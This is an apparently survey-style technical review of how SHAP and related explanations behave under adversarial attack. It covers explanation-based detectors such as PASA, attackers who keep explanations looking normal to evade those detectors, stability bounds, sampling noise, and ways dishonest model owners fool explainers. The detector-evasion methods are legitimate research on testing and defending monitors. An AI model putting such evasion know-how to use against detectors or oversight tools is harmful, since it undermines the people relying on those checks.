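Both formulas add up the absolute changes. PASA compares each total with a threshold learned from 5,000 benign inputs and set to produce a false-alarm rate of 1%, 5% or 10%. Unlike Fidel and colleagues' SHAP detector, PASA needs no attacked examples to set this threshold, but Bhusal and colleagues used some to choose the amount of noise. Noise had a larger effect on attacked images than on clean ones in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but a smaller effect in CIFAR-10.

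Against attackers unaware of their detector, PASA, Bhusal and colleagues report average AUC gains of 14% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet over earlier detectors that don't train on attacked examples. The CIFAR-10 figure seems to describe only one of their two classifiers. With ResNet, PASA averaged 0.93 and the best rival 0.79, but with VGG the averages were 0.80 and 0.79. PASA's detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate varied more, and against the Carlini–Wagner attack it was 82% with ResNet and 7% with VGG.

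Bhusal and colleagues tested informed attackers on CIFAR-10 with ResNet, where PASA had done best. The attackers tried to make the adversarial image's attributions, raw scores, or both resemble those of the clean image.

| What the attack targeted | PASA's AUC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.98 | 0.065 |
| Classifier and attributions | 0.75 | 26.21 |
| Classifier and raw scores | 0.76 | 0.32 |
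| All three | 0.69 | 28.33 |

Every attack still fooled the classifier every time. Bhusal and colleagues call PASA's performance competitive, and on the images from the combined attack it beat four rivals, whose AUCs ranged from 0.35 to 0.59. They also emphasize the extra computing time, but half a minute matters little to an attacker who needs to get only one input through. The attack on the raw scores took a third of a second and reduced the AUC almost as much as the attack on the attributions.

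An AUC of 0.69 is closer to random guessing than to perfect detection, and the paper gives no detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates for these attacks. A better attack might reduce the AUC further.

Detectors that don't use explanations are also vulnerable to attackers who know about them. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes one that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. The detector alone had a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23%, at a 5% false-alarm rate, against an attacker with full knowledge of it.

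### Why can an attacker change the label and keep the explanation?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) found in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* that an attacker with full access to an image classifier and its explainer can manipulate the label and the explanation together. They conjecture that this is possible because of a "prediction–interpretation gap", meaning that each explanation captures only part of what drives the prediction. One explainer might use only gradients, and another only the network's later layers. An attacker then only has to keep that part looking normal and can change the rest.

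They offer two observations in support. First, an input that deceived one explainer rarely deceived another. Inputs designed to deceive the explainer RTS changed its attributions by an average of 0.01, but changed those of another explainer, CAM, by 0.17, compared with 0.22 for an attack that ignored explanations. Second, some explainers were harder to deceive than others, especially those that use the same gradients as the attack. This is reasonable evidence that explainers capture different things, and it suggests checking several at once, as the detector X-Ensemble does. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could target all of them.

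The evidence doesn't show that a complete explanation would solve the problem. An accurate explanation describes why the classifier chose a label, whether or not the label is right. If an attacker alters a photo of a car so that the classifier responds just as it does to ordinary photos of cats, an accurate explanation will look like one for a cat.

The sum rule does limit what an attacker can hide. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for integrated gradients, but note that the limit may be too loose to prevent attacks. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, argue that earlier work made hiding look too easy by checking the attributions for only one class. They check both the original label y and the wrong label y′, add up the absolute changes in each set of attributions, and average the two totals.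 If an attack succeeds, then

average total change ≥ ½ [f_y(x) − f_y′(x)]

where f_y(x) and f_y′(x) are the classifier's scores for the two labels on the original input. The reason is that the attack has to close the gap between the scores, and each set of attributions must change in total by at least as much as its score. If the original scores are 5 and 2, the average total change is at least 1.5. The same argument works for SHAP values when the background data stay fixed.

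In experiments, Boopathy and colleagues found this two-class change hard to suppress even when they allowed larger alterations to the image. A detector should therefore gain something from checking several classes, as Fidel and colleagues' SHAP signatures do. But like Maseno and colleagues' drift measure, the inequality requires the original input, which a detector doesn't have. The attacker may also be able to spread the change thinly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a total change of 1.5 could mean a change of only about 0.0005 per value.

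## Why do SHAP values shift when the input barely changes?

SHAP values can shift a lot after a tiny change to the input, even when nobody is attacking. There are four main causes:

- The model may be steep, so that a small change in the input changes its output a lot.
- A decision tree's output can jump when a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds.
- Under the conditional rule, changing one feature also changes the values that the explainer fills in for missing ones.
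- KernelSHAP and similar estimators rely on random samples, so two runs on exactly the same input can disagree.

### Steep models

If the model's output jumps, at least some of the input's SHAP values must change too, because of the sum rule. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) concludes from this that SHAP values can be stable only if the model is stable.

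SHAP values can shift even when the model's output is flat around the input x. To calculate them, the explainer also runs the model on hybrid inputs, which combine some features of x with filled-in values for the rest. These hybrids can lie far from x. If the model is steep there, a small change in x can change its output on the hybrids enough to shift the SHAP values.

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) compared SHAP explanations for two classifiers on an artificial dataset with two features. The explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied significantly within small neighbourhoods for a two-layer neural network. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mona Rajhans and Vishal Khawarey found a similar link within a single neural network that detects phishing URLs. The features with the steepest gradients also had the largest changes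 in SHAP value under attack.

### Why are gradient attributions more fragile?

Much of the early evidence for unstable explanations concerns gradient-based methods. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) attacked three kinds of attribution, including integrated gradients, without changing the network's predictions. They traced the instability to the curvature of the network's output.

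A plain gradient attribution scores each feature by the slope of the output at a single point. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their output consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. The output is continuous across a kink, but the slope jumps. Take the function f = max(x₁, x₂), which a small network can compute exactly, and use (0, 0) as the baseline:

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SHAP values |
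|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.50) | 0.51 | (1, 0) | (0.51, 0) | (0.26, 0.25) |
| (0.50, 0.51) | 0.51 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.51) | (0.25, 0.26) |

Each feature changes by 0.01 and the output doesn't change. Both gradient methods move all the credit from one feature to the other, while each SHAP value changes by only 0.01. Integrated gradients doesn't prevent the large shift because the straight line from the baseline to the input stays on one side of the kink.

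SHAP with a fixed baseline avoids this problem because it uses the model's outputs, not its gradients. Its values are guaranteed to be stable if there is a limit on how fast the output changes, whereas a gradient method requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes, which a network with kinks doesn't have.

### A simple bound

The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of change in the output to change in the input. Suppose the baseline is fixed and the input changes from x to x′, a Euclidean distance of ε.

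1. For any coalition S, the explainer fills in the same baseline values for x and for x′. The two hybrid inputs therefore differ only in the features that are present, and by at most ε. The coalition's value v(S) moves by at most Lε.
2. Feature i's marginal contribution, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), moves by at most 2Lε, because at worst its two terms move by Lε in opposite directions.
3. The SHAP value is a weighted average of marginal contributions, with weights that add up to 1. It can't move further than the largest of them.

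Each SHAP value therefore satisfies

|φᵢ(x′) − φᵢ(x)| ≤ 2Lε

If the input changes by an amount of size 0.1 and L = 0.5, no SHAP value can move by more than 0.1. With L = 5, the limit is 1. If the model's score lies between 0 and 1, a limit of 1 is almost useless, because a feature could still go from receiving all the credit to none. The bound is informative only when L is small or the change is very small.

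### The general theorem

Chris Lin, Ian Covert and Su-In Lee proved a more general result in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. It limits the Euclidean length of the change in the whole attribution:

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f, x′)‖₂ ≤ g · h · ‖x − x′‖₂

The factor g depends on the missing-feature rule, and h on how the method combines the coalition values.

| Choice | Factor |
|---|---|
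| Baseline rule | g = L |
| Marginal rule | g = L |
| Conditional rule | g = L + 2BM |
| Shapley value, Banzhaf value or leave-one-out | h = 2√d |
| Average output when the feature is present | h = √d |

Here d is the number of features, B is an upper bound on the absolute value of the model's output (1 for a probability), and M measures how fast the conditional distribution changes. The Banzhaf value is similar to the Shapley value but gives every coalition equal weight.

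For SHAP with a fixed baseline, the theorem follows from the simple bound. If each of d values moves by at most 2Lε, the Euclidean length of the change is at most 2√d · Lε. The marginal rule has the same constant because it draws the missing values independently of the input. The rows drawn for x can also be used for x′, and averaging over them can't make the change larger. Leave-one-out also has this constant, so averaging over many coalitions doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee.

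The conditional rule needs the extra term 2BM because the filled-in values depend on the input. Lin and colleagues define M using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For every coalition, the total variation distance between the conditional distributions for x and x′ must be at most M times the distance between the two inputs' present features.

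If the features are independent, M is 0 and the conditional rule has the same constant as the others. For normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues give the formula

M = ½ √[λ_max(Σ⁻¹) − λ_min(Σ⁻¹)]

where the λ terms are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the inverse covariance matrix. For two features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, this becomes ½ √[1/(1 − ρ) − 1/(1 + ρ)]. It gives an M of 0.58 for a correlation of 0.5, 1.54 for 0.9, and 4.99 for 0.99. With B = 1, a correlation of 0.99 adds almost 10 to L.

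Under perfect correlation, M is infinite. If two features are always equal, the explainer must fill in 1.00 for feature 2 when feature 1 is 1.00, and 1.01 when feature 1 is 1.01. The two conditional distributions don't overlap, so the distance between them is 1 however small the change in feature 1.

The bound is infinite even with the exact value of M, so estimating M with Pinsker's inequality can't be the whole cause. Lin and colleagues attribute the infinite bound to the looseness of that inequality, but the deeper problem is that total variation distance treats 1.00 and 1.01 as no more alike than 1 and 100. In this example, changing feature 1 by 0.1 also changes the filled-in feature 2 by 0.1. The completed input therefore moves by about 0.14, and the coalition value changes by at most about 0.14L. The conditional rule makes SHAP only slightly less stable here.

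### How close do real changes come to the bound?

Lin and colleagues tested the theorem on a logistic regression with four artificial features, two of them perfectly correlated. They took 50 test inputs, added random changes of different sizes, and recorded the largest change in the SHAP values at each size. For the baseline and marginal rules, the largest changes were below the bound. For the conditional rule, they were larger but still finite. They also grew in proportion to the model's coefficients, as the theorem predicts.

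The paper charts the gaps between measurement and theory but gives no ratio. A rough calculation shows how loose the bound is. For a logistic regression, L is a quarter of the length of the coefficient vector. The coefficients that generated the labels were 5, 0, 3 and 1, so if the trained model had recovered them exactly, L would be about 1.48. For a change of size 2, the largest in the experiment, the bound would be 2√4 × 1.48 × 2, or about 11.8. Each of the four SHAP values lies between −1 and 1, so two attributions can be at most 4 apart, and the bound would be useless for any change larger than about 0.7.

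This is partly because L describes the steepest place in the input space, while most inputs lie in flatter regions. Lin and colleagues suggest that bounds for a particular region and size of change could be tighter. However, their random changes probably understate what an attacker can do, because an attacker would search for the direction that moves the SHAP values most and would get closer to the bound than 50 random attempts.

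### Jumps in tree models

The theorem gives no bound for tree models. A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and gives one output per box. The output jumps at the edges between boxes, so the Lipschitz constant L is infinite.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that a decision tree's marginal SHAP values and TreeSHAP values also change only in jumps. Extending every threshold in the tree across the whole input space produces a grid, and the attributions are constant within each cell. The grid can be finer than the tree's boxes, so the attributions can jump where the output doesn't.

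Suppose a tree outputs 1 if feature 1 is above 0.5 or feature 2 is above 0.3, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is (0, 0).

- At (0.60, 0.29), only feature 1 is above its threshold. The SHAP values are 1 and 0.
- At (0.60, 0.31), either feature would be enough by itself, so they share the credit. The SHAP values are 0.5 and 0.5.

The score is 1 both times, but changing feature 2 by 0.02 halves feature 1's SHAP value, even though feature 1 itself did not change.

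### XGBoost under attack

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey measured the effects on both predictions and explanations for two popular kinds of tree ensemble, random forests and XGBoost, using one dataset of phishing URLs and three of network traffic. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting the previous ones, and adds up their outputs.

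Their Robustness Index is the classifier's average accuracy as the attack grows from nothing to its maximum size:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

Here ε is the largest change to any one feature, and ε_max is 0.3 standard deviations. A classifier that is always right scores 1.

The Explainability Stability Index describes how early the explanation changes. Let D(ε) be the average absolute change in a SHAP value under an attack of size ε. Then

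ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) ∫ D(ε)/D(ε_max) dε, from 0 to ε_max

The ESI is 0.5 if the SHAP values drift steadily as the attack grows, close to 0 if most of the drift comes at the start, and close to 1 if most of it comes at the end. Rajhans and Khawarey used ten equally spaced attack sizes including zero, so the ESI would be 0.056 if all the drift happened by the first nonzero size.

The table shows XGBoost's RI under two attacks, ZOO and Square Attack, and the ESI of both models under ZOO.

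| Dataset | XGBoost RI, ZOO | XGBoost RI, Square Attack | XGBoost ESI | Random forest ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 | 0.287 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 | 0.142 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 | 0.214 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 | 0.140 |

XGBoost looks almost invulnerable on three of the four datasets when judged by ZOO alone. ZOO is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time slightly and measuring how the classifier's error changes. Inside a cell of the grid, a small change to a feature doesn't change the error, so the estimated gradient is zero and ZOO moves in a more or less random direction. On the phishing data, raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 did not change XGBoost's RI.

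Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that increase the error, rather than estimating slopes, so it can find a change that crosses a threshold. With only 150 queries per input, it reduced XGBoost's RI on the phishing data from 0.98 to 0.36, so XGBoost's apparent robustness came from a weakness in ZOO.

Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that an attack too weak to fool a classifier can still disrupt its explanation. The tree example above shows that this is possible, but a low ESI is not good evidence for it. The index divides the drift by its own maximum, so it measures how early the SHAP values move, not how far. A model whose SHAP values barely change could still have an ESI of 0.06. On HIKARI-2021, XGBoost's score of 0.056 means that essentially all the drift had happened by the smallest attack size, about 0.03 standard deviations. We would expect such early drift if the SHAP values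 move in jumps.

Absolute drift is also hard to compare between models whose SHAP values are in different units. Under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, XGBoost's average drift per feature was about ten times the random forest's, but XGBoost's SHAP values are in log-odds and the random forest's are in probabilities. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by at most a quarter as much, so a large part of the tenfold difference may come from the units.

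The ranking of the two models is uncertain too. When Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the random forest had the higher ESI in all five runs on UNSW-NB15, but in only three on NF-ToN-IoT. Under Square Attack, the ranking was the same on two datasets and reversed on HIKARI-2021, while the models were roughly tied on NF-ToN-IoT. The finding about ZOO is much firmer, since the gap between the two attacks averaged over 0.5 on every dataset and varied little between seeds.

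### Sampling noise

Under the marginal rule, the choice of background rows adds noise to the estimates, on top of the noise from sampling coalitions. Lin and colleagues add a term to their bound for the choice of rows. This term doesn't shrink as the change to the input shrinks, but it is zero with a fixed baseline.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random draws, bounds the sampling noise. For a score between 0 and 1, it guarantees that an average over 100 rows is within about 0.14 of the true coalition value with 95% probability. Reducing that margin to 0.05 takes about 740 rows. The typical error is smaller than these worst-case figures.

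Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran KernelSHAP five times on each test input, with the same trained model but a different sample of 100 background rows each time. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset that describes borrowers with ten features, two runs ranked different features as most important 42.9% of the time. Explanations of very confident predictions also varied. On two smaller datasets, the feature that usually ranked first did so in 96–97% of runs.

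The SHAP values themselves moved very little. On Give Me Some Credit, their average Euclidean distance from values calculated with the full background data was 0.006 to 0.010, depending on the model. The rankings changed because several features had nearly equal SHAP values. Sampling noise is therefore a bigger problem for a detector that checks which features rank highest than for one that checks the size of the values.

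More background rows reduce the noise. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports running KernelSHAP 20 times on one fixed neural network. With 50 background rows, 11% of feature pairs were unstable, meaning that the two features swapped order in more than 10% of comparisons. With 200 rows, 4% were unstable. Retraining the network from a different random start made 87% of pairs unstable, so anyone who retrains a classifier should probably retrain its detector as well.

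A detector can also use the same background rows for every input. This removes the variation between runs but not the error, because the chosen rows may be unrepresentative. Hwang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they replaced the random rows with the centres of clusters in the data. The runs agreed much more closely, but on Give Me Some Credit the values were three to eight times further from those calculated with the full data. That may be acceptable for a detector, which needs consistent values more than accurate ones.

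### Drift in a credit model

Baviskar (2025) reports in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* that explanations can drift before a model's performance visibly suffers. Baviskar used FGSM and PGD to attack a small neural network that predicts whether borrowers will default, and measured its performance by AUROC (also called AUC).

The AUROC was 0.735 on clean data. Under PGD, it fell to about 0.712 when each feature could change by up to 0.01, and to 0.658 when the limit was 0.05. Baviskar compared the SHAP values of clean and altered inputs using the correlation between feature rankings and cosine similarity, which is 1 when two attributions have the same proportions. Both measures fell under attack. Baviskar reports that the important features could shift substantially while the AUROC was still within a few percentage points of its clean value, and suggests using this drift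 as an early warning.

The paper gives no figures for either similarity measure, so readers can't tell how large the drift was or how it compares with the noise between two runs on the same input. The model's outputs can also change while AUROC stays the same, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an attack raised every borrower's score by 0.1, the AUROC would not change, but each borrower's SHAP values would have to rise by 0.1 in total. As with Maseno and colleagues' drift measure, some of the drift Baviskar describes may reflect changes in the scores.

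## Should explanations stay still or change under attack?

Researchers call explanations "robust" in two senses that can conflict. An analyst who reads explanations wants them to stay the same when a small change to the input does not change the label. A detector works only if the explanation changes recognizably when tampering changes the label. An explainer that returned the same numbers for every input would be perfectly stable, but a detector could not use it to find tampering.

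*On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem with some defences that train a model to keep its explanations steady. The training rewards any explanation that doesn't change, so a model could do well by giving the same explanation for every input.

Their experiments also show that the same measurement can be good or bad depending on how the explanation is used. They attacked image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and explained the predictions with GradCAM, which draws a heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. One attack changed the label but kept the heat map nearly the same. Accuracy fell from over 91% to 0%, while the mean squared difference between the old and new heat maps was only 0.001. When the attack instead changed the heat map as much as possible, the difference was 0.339. An analyst would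 consider a difference of 0.001 excellent stability, but it leaves a detector almost no change to find.

*SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's survey of attacks on explanations, found that researchers use "attributional robustness" to mean different things. Some definitions require similar explanations for all nearby inputs, and others only for nearby inputs with the same label. The narrower definition makes sense because, when the label changes, the explanation answers a different question, such as "Why is this a cat?" instead of "Why is this a dog?" Noppel and Wressnegger warn that enforcing any of the stability definitions they examined helps an attacker who wants to change the label and keep the explanation. This is clearest for the broader definition, since the narrower one doesn't restrict how the explanation behaves when the label changes.

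A changed explanation isn't always a fault, even when the label stays the same. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that the model's reasoning may have changed. An unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, because with two possible labels, a model that reasoned at random would repeat its answer half the time.

### What the sum rule guarantees

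By the sum rule, with a fixed starting value, the SHAP values must move by at least as much in total as the score does. If the score for a class falls from 0.95 to 0.05, then

Σ |φᵢ(x′) − φᵢ(x)| ≥ |f(x′) − f(x)| = 0.9

The inequality also implies that if a defender could guarantee that no permitted attack moves the SHAP values by more than 0.2 in total, the score couldn't move by more than 0.2 either. The classifier would then be robust, except on inputs already close to the decision boundary, and there would be little need for a detector.

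All of this follows from the definitions, without any experiment. So do three reasons why the guaranteed movement of 0.9 doesn't secure a detector.

**The attacker may be able to spread the movement across many SHAP values.** A total movement of 0.9 averages about 0.0003 per value over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Spreading the movement also shrinks the squared distance, which is 0.81 if one SHAP value moves by 0.9 but less than 0.0003 if all 3,072 share the movement equally. Small movements are harder to achieve in network traffic, which has fewer features. With the 39 that Sharma and colleagues used, the average movement would be at least 0.023.

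The detector never sees the clean original. If the altered input scores 0.05, its SHAP values have the same total as those of any unaltered input with that score, so any sign of tampering must be in how SHAP divides that total among the features.

**The explainer may switch classes.** Suppose it explains whichever class the model predicts, and there are two classes, A and B, each with a starting value of 0.5.

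| | Clean input | Altered input | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for A | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.9 |
| Sum of SHAP values for A | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.9 |
| Sum for the predicted class | 0.45 (for A) | 0.45 (for B) | 0 |

When the scores for two classes, A and B, add up to 1, the SHAP values for B are those for A with the signs reversed. If an attack flipped the prediction from A to B and changed the values for A from (0.30, 0.15) to (−0.30, −0.15), an explainer that explains the predicted class would show (0.30, 0.15) both times. Always explaining the same class avoids this, but the other two problems remain.

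An attacker therefore doesn't need to preserve the original explanation, only to produce one that is typical of the new label. Noppel and Wressnegger describe doing this by copying the explanation of a genuine input. Hahnemann and colleagues tried what sounds like a harder attack, changing the label and also forcing the heat map to show a square, which looks nothing like an ordinary GradCAM explanation. On undefended classifiers, accuracy fell to 0% and 99.3% of the heat maps were close enough to the square to count as fooled, using a threshold based on the judgements of seven people. An ordinary-looking explanation for the wrong label would probably be no harder to produce. However, GradCAM is particularly easy to manipulate, so the same attack might succeed less often against SHAP.

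### What a useful variant would have to do

A SHAP variant that served both the analyst and the detector would need to meet two conditions for every altered input within the attack limit:

- If the label is unchanged, the attribution stays close to the original.
- If the label has changed, the altered features rank among the most important for the new label.

Suppose an attacker swaps two words in a phishing email and a filter then labels it harmless. A useful explanation of that label would rank those two words highest. An analyst could then remove them and check whether the label changes. Wang and Jia designed EnsembleSHAP to guarantee something similar for attacks that change only a few features.

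Noppel and Wressnegger point out that requiring only a large change in the explanation whenever the label flips would help an attacker who wants the explanation to be as different as possible, perhaps to distract the analyst. The second condition avoids this by specifying what the explanation has to reveal.

The conditions have limits. FGSM changes nearly every pixel in an image, so a list of altered features would cover almost the whole picture. Unmodified inputs also have top-ranked features, so a high rank shows an analyst where to look but doesn't prove tampering. Two almost identical inputs on either side of the decision boundary may need very different explanations, so the attribution would have to change abruptly there. A guarantee that the attribution changes only gradually everywhere, such as a small Lipschitz constant, would rule that out.

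### Sensitivity as a test of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, propose testing faithfulness with edits that change the label. They argue that if a small edit fools the model, the model's reasoning must have changed, and a faithful explanation should change too. They call the size of the change in the explanation adversarial sensitivity.

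They fine-tuned two language models, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT, on film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and hateful tweets. They then edited the texts in three ways: replacing words with similar ones, altering characters within words, and changing details such as names, places and numbers. They kept an edited text only if the model gave a different label with at least 70% confidence. To compare explanations, they used a rank correlation τ, which is 1 if two explanations put the words in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. The distance is

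d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

so identical rankings score 0, unrelated rankings about 0.5 and reversed rankings 1.

The table shows the average distances for BERT on film reviews. It also includes comprehensiveness, an older test of how far the model's confidence falls when an explainer's highest-ranked words are removed. LIME fits a simple linear model around each input, and the "× input" methods multiply each attribution by the input.

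| Explainer | Word edits | Character edits | Name and number edits | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

SHAP scored between 0.52 and 0.86 across all the models, datasets and edits, and the plain gradient scored between 0.04 and 0.34. SHAP and LIME did well on both kinds of test. Gradient × input was among the most sensitive methods but had low comprehensiveness. Some of the figures are weakly supported, because name and number edits rarely fooled the models, and on the tweets both models were only 52–54% accurate before any attack.

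The results are encouraging for SHAP, but an explainer that ranked words at random would score about 0.5, well above the plain gradient. Manna and Sett call their test necessary but not sufficient, so passing it doesn't prove that an explainer is faithful.

Adversarial sensitivity may not be necessary for a faithful explanation either. The gradient of a linear model describes the model exactly, yet its adversarial sensitivity is zero because the gradient is the same for every input.

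Switching the explained label could also raise the scores. With two labels, explaining the new label instead of the old one reverses the SHAP ranking even if the text hasn't changed. That would fit SHAP's lower scores on AG News, which has four labels.

The test compares each edited text with its original but doesn't check whether the edited words rank highly, which is the larger limitation for a detector. SHAP could score 0.8 on this test while giving the attacker's words almost no weight.

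### Does stability cost faithfulness?

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness. If the model is robust, its explanations are robust without becoming less faithful. For other models, replacing the model with a weighted average of its outputs at nearby inputs can stabilize the explanation, but the explanation may then describe the original model less faithfully. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and support their theory with experiments on six explanation methods.

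Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, treat the trade-off as an optimization problem. In a simple version, two similar inputs have gradients of 0 and 1, and their explanations e₁ and e₂ minimize

e₁² + (e₂ − 1)² + λ(e₁ − e₂)²

The first two terms penalize differences from the true gradients, and the last penalizes differences between the explanations. The explanations are 0 and 1 with λ = 0, 1/3 and 2/3 with λ = 1, and about 0.48 and 0.52 with λ = 10. As λ grows, both approach 0.5, which is the constant explainer again. In a linear model the two gradients would be equal, so the explanations could match both the gradients and each other.

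These results concern gradients, so they are only indirect evidence about SHAP. For f = x² at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 2 but the SHAP value is 1. Tadesse and colleagues' main definition of faithfulness is closeness to the gradient, so even an exact SHAP value would count as inaccurate under it.

Stability and faithfulness may also improve together. Suppose that removing a word lowers a model's score by 0.30 in one sentence and by 0.32 in a near copy, but the explainer credits the word with 0.30 and 0.70. The second figure is wrong by 0.38, so the explanation is both unstable and unfaithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) shows more generally that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, it must be inaccurate for some nearby input. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also notes that explanations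 can change faster than the function they describe. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones, although the relationship may depend on how one measures faithfulness.

The experimental support is harder to judge. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that a smoothing method called MeTFA slightly lowered the usual faithfulness scores of some explainers but significantly raised their scores on new measures of "robust faithfulness". The paper suggests that the unsmoothed explanations had overfitted to fragile features. However, measures designed around robustness may favour smoothed explanations. Ju and colleagues showed that changing how a test modified sentences could make any of three attribution methods come out best.

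Fragile features may also be the ones a detector needs. Fidel and colleagues built their SHAP detector on the theory that attacks exploit fragile patterns, so an explanation that smooths those patterns away could hide the attack.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of change. KernelSHAP's sampling noise carries no information about the model, so removing it makes explanations both steadier and more accurate. But when an attack lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.05, a faithful explanation of that score has to change too. Tan and Tian's case for robust models doesn't apply here, because a successful evasion attack shows that the model wasn't robust at that input.

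## Does filling in missing features more realistically make SHAP robust?

Filling in missing features more realistically can stop some dishonest model owners from manipulating SHAP. Few studies have tested whether it also makes detectors harder to evade.

Under the baseline and marginal rules, many of the hybrid inputs that SHAP creates could never occur in real data. Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that the owner of a biased model can hide the bias by making the model give unbiased predictions only on those inputs.

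*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes the dishonest owner's system as two models and a classifier that switches between them. The classifier predicts whether an input is real or comes from an explainer. It sends inputs it classifies as real to the biased model and the rest to a harmless one. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, its balanced accuracy was 99% for inputs from the explainer LIME and 82% for inputs from SHAP. The repairs below are meant to make SHAP's inputs harder to recognize, or to reduce the influence of the unrealistic ones.

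### Sampling closer to the data

Neighbourhood SHAP, from *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021), gives more weight to background rows that are close to the input being explained. Suppose there are two background rows, a near one with a model score of 0.9 and a far one with a score of 0.1. Ordinary SHAP starts from their average, 0.5. If the near row has a weight of 0.8, neighbourhood SHAP starts from their weighted average, 0.74. For an input that scores 0.9, the SHAP values add up to 0.4 with ordinary SHAP and 0.16 with neighbourhood SHAP.

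Carmichael and Scheirer say that neighbourhood SHAP weakens the dishonest owner's attack, but they find it unclear whether the method keeps SHAP's formal properties. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* states that all the Shapley axioms still hold. This is true for any single input, because the Shapley formula works with any value function. However, the starting value now varies between inputs, so the total of the SHAP values no longer rises and falls exactly with the score.

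Another option is to train a generative model on real data and use it to fill in the missing values. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) applies this to SHAP, LIME and the related method IME, using three kinds of generator. The new samples need not change explanations much; for one classifier on COMPAS, the values from SHAP and its generative version differed by an average of 0.03. The protection depends on how well the generator fits the data, since the owner's switch can still detect unrealistic samples.

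Knockoff imputation has a firmer theoretical basis. Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features, built so that swapping any set of features for their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Hybrids of real features and knockoffs therefore follow the same distribution as real data, so the owner's switch cannot distinguish the two. One set of knockoffs also works for every coalition, whereas the conditional rule needs a different distribution for each one. On a dataset of German loan applicants, ordinary SHAP did not reveal an adversarial model's reliance on gender, while SHAP with knockoffs revealed it for most applicants.

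The drawback is that the knockoffs for an input depend on all its features, including the ones SHAP treats as missing. The filled-in values therefore stay too close to the originals, which tends to make the SHAP values too small. In the extreme case, the knockoffs are an exact copy of the data, which the definition allows. Every hybrid is then identical to the original input, so the hybrids are perfectly realistic, but every SHAP value is zero and the explanation is useless.

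### Conditional SHAP

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* proposes two ways to apply the conditional rule, which fills in missing values from matching cases. One uses a generative model to supply the missing values. The other trains a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the coalition value directly from the present features.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, found problems with both the generative model and the surrogate. When they used a generative model to fill in parts of small photographs, it also changed parts that should have stayed fixed, such as the colour of a truck. With continuous data, each exact value may occur only once, so a flexible enough surrogate can learn to identify a whole training example from any one of its features. If it does, every non-empty coalition of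 features gets the same value, and every feature gets an equal share of the credit, even if the model doesn't use it.

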